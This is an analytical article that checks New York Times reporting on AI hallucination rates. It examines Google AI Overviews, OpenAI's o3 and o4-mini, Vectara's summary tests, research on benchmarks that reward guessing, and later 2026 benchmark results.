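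The second objection is stronger. OpenAI designed SimpleQA for use without internet access and chose questions that at least one AI model had gotten wrong in a preliminary screening, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. People also ask Google many easier questions, so 9% may well be too high for ordinary searches. The Times article gives no figure from Google for ordinary searches. The Decoder adds that the study did not test whether people would have found better answers in the ordinary search results.

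### Tens of millions of errors an hour?

The article's most widely repeated claim was that Google provides "tens of millions of erroneous answers every hour". The calculation starts from Google's total of more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 571 million an hour. Nine percent of that is about 51 million.

This wrongly assumes that every Google search produces an AI Overview and is as hard as a SimpleQA question. Oumi's own program sometimes had to repeat a search because no Overview appeared, and many searches are just attempts to reach a particular website.

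The article doesn't say what share of searches show an Overview. At a 9% error rate, Overviews would need to appear on about 39% of searches to produce 20 million errors an hour, the least that "tens of millions" can mean. If they appeared on 20% of searches, there would be about 10 million errors an hour. If the error rate on everyday searches were also lower, at 3%, there would be about 3.4 million, which is still a very large number. The Times's figure is therefore an upper estimate.

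### Correct answers without support

Google's Overviews became more accurate between October and February, but fewer of their answers could be confirmed from the links. The share of correct answers that were ungrounded, meaning the links did not fully support them, rose from 37% to 56%. In February, 91% of all answers were correct and 44% of those were fully supported, so about 40% of all answers were both correct and fully supported (0.91 × 0.44). Oumi's own figure is 39%. The same calculation for October gives about 54%.

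"Ungrounded" is a strict label, however, because a single unsupported detail makes the whole Overview ungrounded. Oumi found that the linked passages supported 67% of individual claims. HallOumi++ can separate common knowledge and reasonable inferences from what it labels a "lie", but Oumi's published figures combine these categories, so some of the unsupported claims must be benign hallucinations.

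The Times wrote that the linked websites did not completely support these answers, but Oumi compared the Overviews only with the specific passages that Google had linked to, along with page titles and addresses. Oumi acknowledges that Google may have used other parts of the same pages, or sources that it did not show. A reader might therefore find the missing support by reading the whole page. But Oumi used the same method in both rounds, so this limitation does little to explain the rise from 37% to 56%.

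The strict label also helps explain why Oumi's figures are so much higher than Vectara's. Vectara told its models to use only the passage and gave each summary one score. Oumi checked every claim in answers that Google had written for its users under instructions Oumi could not see.

The article's examples show that errors can come from the search results or from the way the model uses them. Google said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but the museum opened on May 11, 1986. One of Google's three links gave no date, another was vague, and the third, a Wikipedia page, gave both years. Better sources might have prevented this error. Google also said there was no record of Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, even though it linked to the correct page, which listed him.

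In another case, the source itself was false. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a blog post about a made-up hot dog eating championship in South Dakota and put himself first among tech journalists. A day later, Google ranked him first too, citing his win. Google said most such examples involve searches that people would not really make.

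## Do newer reasoning models hallucinate more, as the Times reported in May 2025?

Metz and Weise correctly reported on May 5, 2025, that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini hallucinated more than the older o1 on the company's own tests, but their article was too broad about reasoning models. o1 was also a reasoning model, and several other reasoning models available that spring had low hallucination rates. GPT-5, OpenAI's next reasoning model, made far fewer errors than o3 in long answers.

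### The article's evidence

The article opens with a mistake by an AI support bot at Cursor, a company that makes a tool for programmers. In April 2025 the bot told several customers that they could no longer use Cursor on more than one computer, and some canceled their accounts. The company's chief executive, Michael Truell, then explained on Reddit that there was no such policy. The article does not identify the model behind the bot, so the story shows how a hallucination can hurt a business but is not evidence about reasoning models.

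Metz and Weise based this claim mainly on OpenAI's tests. According to the Star's reprint of their article, o3 hallucinated 33% of the time on PersonQA, OpenAI's internal benchmark of questions about people, which was more than twice o1's rate. The rate for o4-mini was 48%. On another benchmark, SimpleQA, the rates were 44% for o1, 51% for o3 and 79% for o4-mini. Metz and Weise also reported that independent tests found rising rates for reasoning models from Google and DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Gaby Raila, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that hallucinations are "not inherently more prevalent in reasoning models" and that the company was working to reduce the rates of o3 and o4-mini.

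### What the accuracy figures add

The rates come from the system card that OpenAI (2025) published with the two models on April 16. The same table lists each model's accuracy, which the article left out. OpenAI's description suggests that both rates cover only the questions a model attempted, but then they would add up to 100%, and for o1 on PersonQA they add up to 63%. They are almost certainly shares of all questions, in which case the remainder is the share on which the model abstained:

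| Test and model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, as a share of attempted answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PersonQA, o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| PersonQA, o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| PersonQA, o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |
| SimpleQA, o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 48% |
| SimpleQA, o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 51% |
| SimpleQA, o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% | 80% |

On PersonQA, o3 answered 29 more of every 100 questions than o1 did, getting 12 more right and 17 more wrong. If o3 had answered that many questions at o1's error rate per answer, it would have gotten about 23% of all questions wrong instead of 33%, so answering more questions does not explain the whole increase. Harder questions may explain some of the rest, since o1 probably declined the ones that were hardest for it. The table does not show whether o3 did worse on the questions that both models attempted.

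OpenAI gave part of this explanation in the system card, noting that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", both right and wrong. The Times article reported only OpenAI's remark that the cause needed more research.

The gap between o1's 44% and o4-mini's 79% on SimpleQA is partly due to model size. OpenAI expected o4-mini to do worse on PersonQA because smaller models have less world knowledge, and the system card includes no older small model to compare it with.

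In Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025), Tim Sanders, an executive fellow at Harvard Business School and a vice president at the software marketplace G2, disputed the Times article. He argued that a reasoning model hallucinates more because it takes "more swings at the plate", guessing repeatedly until it reaches a satisfactory answer. He thus accepts that o3 hallucinates more and treats this as a side effect of tackling harder problems.

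Later results suggest that defense is too generous. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) measures the share of factual claims that were wrong in models' long answers, a rate that doesn't automatically rise when a model makes more claims. When the models wrote biographies without web access, 24.2% of o3's claims were wrong, according to the chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. Every other model on the chart except o4-mini stayed below 8%, including GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model.

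This is probably the best evidence for the Times's claim, and OpenAI published it three months after the article. It also limits the claim. The reasoning version of GPT-5 got only 3.7% of its statements wrong, so OpenAI could largely fix whatever was wrong with o3 without giving up reasoning.

### Were other companies' models getting worse?

The article took its figures for other companies from Vectara's test of news summaries. It reported hallucination rates of 14.3% for DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, and 6.8% for o3, when the best systems were at 1% or 2%. Those figures match Vectara's April 29 update of its table, but the table also includes reasoning models that did well. OpenAI's o3-mini-high tied for second place at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was at 1.1%.

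Comparing related models from the same company is fairer than comparing the extremes:

| Company | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek | V3: 3.9% | R1: 14.3% |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5-32B: 3.0% | QwQ-32B: 16.1% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 1.5% | o1: 2.4% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash (experimental): 1.3% | Flash Thinking: 1.8% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 4.4% | The same model, reasoning: 4.5% |

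The reasoning model has the higher rate in every row, but only the two Chinese companies show a large gap. On 831 articles, Google's difference comes to about four summaries and Anthropic's to one. Anthropic's row is the cleanest comparison because Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without reasoning, and reasoning made practically no difference to its rate. DeepSeek's rate also rose without reasoning, doubling to 8.0% in a March 2025 update of V3.

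The choice of judge also matters. Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* regraded the summaries with a Google method that averages the verdicts of large language models. R1 still did worse than V3, but by a small margin, with hallucination rates of 3.1% to 4.4% against 2.0% to 3.0%, depending on which two models did the judging. For OpenAI's models the result reversed, and o1 did slightly better than GPT-4o with every pair of judges. Vectara concluded that it was "too early to draw conclusions" about reasoning models.

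OpenAI's first reasoning models looked like an improvement on SimpleQA. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that o1-preview and o1-mini declined to answer more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, perhaps because reasoning helped them identify questions they could not answer correctly. In August 2025, OpenAI listed a lower hallucination rate on the test for o3 (46%, down from 51% in April) than for GPT-4o (52%). OpenAI cautions that such values vary between versions of a model, and the five-point change in o3's rate is large relative to the seven-point gap between o1 and o3 in the Times's article.

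### Do errors build up as a model reasons?

Metz and Weise offered two explanations for the rise, one of which concerns training. AI companies had used up nearly all the English text on the internet, so they turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. Laura Perez-Beltrachini, a researcher at the University of Edinburgh, told the Times that models trained this way focus on one task and "start forgetting about others".

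The other explanation is that a reasoning model can hallucinate at each step, and the errors compound. The article also weakens this explanation by reporting that the steps a bot displays are often unrelated to its final answer, so an error in a displayed step may not affect the answer.

In *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?*, Vectara tested the second explanation by giving V3 the reasoning R1 had written for each article and telling it to use that reasoning in a summary. If R1's errors came from its reasoning, V3 should have picked up many of them. Instead, V3's hallucination rate fell from 3.9% to 3.3%. When the researchers just told V3 to think step by step, the rate fell to 1.5%.

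The drop to 3.3% amounts to only about five summaries and could be chance, but a rise toward R1's 14.3% would have been easy to see. V3 was given the article and may not have used steps that contradicted it, so the experiment doesn't prove that R1's own errors never compound. It does make compounding an unlikely explanation for R1's high rate on this task. The experiment doesn't rule out Vectara's guess that the cause was something specific to the way DeepSeek had trained R1.

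Many of R1's hallucinations were also harmless. Five people reviewed 50 pairs of summaries and found hallucinations in 46 of R1's and 19 of V3's. They classed 33 of R1's as benign, such as writing "cannabis" where an article about a police raid on a "grow house" mentioned only plants. That leaves 13 R1 summaries with hallucinations that weren't benign, compared with 12 for V3.

But Vectara had drawn the 50 pairs at random from articles on which HHEM flagged one model's summary and passed the other's. HHEM flagged R1 far more often, so in most pairs the flagged summary must have been R1's. Vectara acknowledges that this selection may have inflated the benign share. The sample cannot show how often either model hallucinates, or that the two are equally prone to serious errors. Still, if 13 in 46 were typical of all the R1 summaries that HHEM flagged, about 4% of R1's summaries would contain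 a serious hallucination, which is close to what the other judges found. Much of the 14.3% was probably accurate background that R1 had been told to leave out, though a reader of the Times's article would reasonably have taken the figure as a rate of invented facts.

### Tests that reward guessing

In September 2025, four researchers, three of them at OpenAI, published a more general account of why models guess, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). In their opening example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

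The first half of their argument concerns pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Suppose someone mixes true statements and plausible false ones in equal parts and asks the model to sort them, counting a statement as true if the model gives it a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's rate of generating errors is at least

2 × (its error rate at sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

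where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements, and δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities are calibrated. For birthdays |V|/|E| is tiny, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and the researchers argue that δ is small after pretraining. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model that has not learned it cannot sort true from false and will also get it wrong when writing. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays, even if the text contains no errors.

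A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues also argue that developers discourage that answer. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns none, so it scores best by always guessing. Kalai and colleagues think that adding more hallucination tests won't help much while the main benchmarks keep this scoring, and they want those benchmarks to stop penalizing uncertainty.

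OpenAI's own PersonQA results show the effect of the scoring. On accuracy alone, o3 leads o1 by 59 to 47. If each wrong answer loses a point, o1 leads o3 by 31 to 26, and o4-mini scores −12.

The paper's argument explains why models guess in general, but it is less helpful in explaining why o3 guessed more than o1, since developers scored both on accuracy benchmarks. Heavier reinforcement learning could have strengthened the incentive to guess, but the paper does not test this on either model.

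Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* reports that a widely used overall ranking of AI models now bases 5% of its score on how well models avoid hallucinations. Accuracy on the same test still counts for twice as much.

### Answers from memory since GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and its biggest change on SimpleQA was in the small model. Without web access, gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% of the questions right and 26% wrong, and it abstained on the other 52%, according to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*. In the same comparison, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer model got slightly fewer questions right but gave about a third as many wrong answers, mainly because it abstained much more often.

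The larger gpt-5-thinking improved much less, giving wrong answers 40% of the time, compared with 46% for o3. A researcher quoted in Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do* found that GPT-5 still got 39% of citations wrong without internet access, although GPT-4o had made about twice as many such errors.

The best later data series comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. Its main score runs from −100 to 100. Right answers raise it, wrong answers lower it and abstentions carry no penalty, so a model that is wrong as often as it is right scores zero.

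Only three models scored above zero in the original paper, led by Claude 4.1 Opus with 4.8. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Google's new model soon reached 13, mainly because of its accuracy. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 had 43, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. Both are reasoning models. Fable had the highest accuracy, 67%, so Astra must have scored higher by giving fewer wrong answers.

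In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy from its test. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on the revised test with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", but it divides wrong answers by the number of questions a model did not answer correctly, rather than by all questions. By that definition, o3's rate on PersonQA would be 80% and o1's 30%, so the two kinds of rate are not directly comparable. A model can also get a low rate on Artificial Analysis's measure by rarely answering. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in September, at 1%, and it almost certainly declined to answer nearly every question it did not know.

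If the main score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, Fable 5.1, which got 68% of the revised questions right and scored 46, got about 22% wrong. Carbon's score of 54 and rate of 11% imply that it got roughly 59% right and 5% wrong, and left most of the rest unanswered. Fable therefore answered more questions correctly than Carbon but made far more false statements, much as o3 did compared with o1. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has a rate of only 4%, but it probably got fewer than half the questions right, because it isn't in the top three.

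Anthropic's own figures show that Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier 2026 model, also still made many errors. According to the figures hugobowne reproduces in *Honesty & Hallucinations*, the model answered 60.1% of a set of hard factual questions correctly and was unsure about 12.9%, which leaves about 27% wrong.

### Answers with web search

Web search reduced errors in long answers. With browsing turned on, 5.7% of o3's claims in biographies were wrong, down from 24.2%. The reasoning version of GPT-5 saw its error rate fall from 3.7% to 1.0%, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. On two other sets of questions, its rates with browsing were 0.7% and 0.8%, compared with 4.5% and 5.1% for o3. OpenAI used o3 to check the claims in these tests.

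OpenAI also tested GPT-5 with browsing on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. The reasoning version of GPT-5 produced 78% fewer responses with a major factual error than o3. An automated grader checked the responses and agreed with human reviewers on 75% of claims. When OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to catch errors the reviewers had missed.

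The newest results are harder to compare with those of 2025. The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports neither SimpleQA nor PersonQA results and does not specify whether the models could search. OpenAI tested Astra on conversations in which users of earlier models had reported factual errors, and found substantially fewer errors than with GPT-5.6 Sol. It warns that error rates are much higher on these conversations than in ordinary use. Choosing cases where earlier models had failed also puts those models at a disadvantage, which may explain some of Astra's lead.
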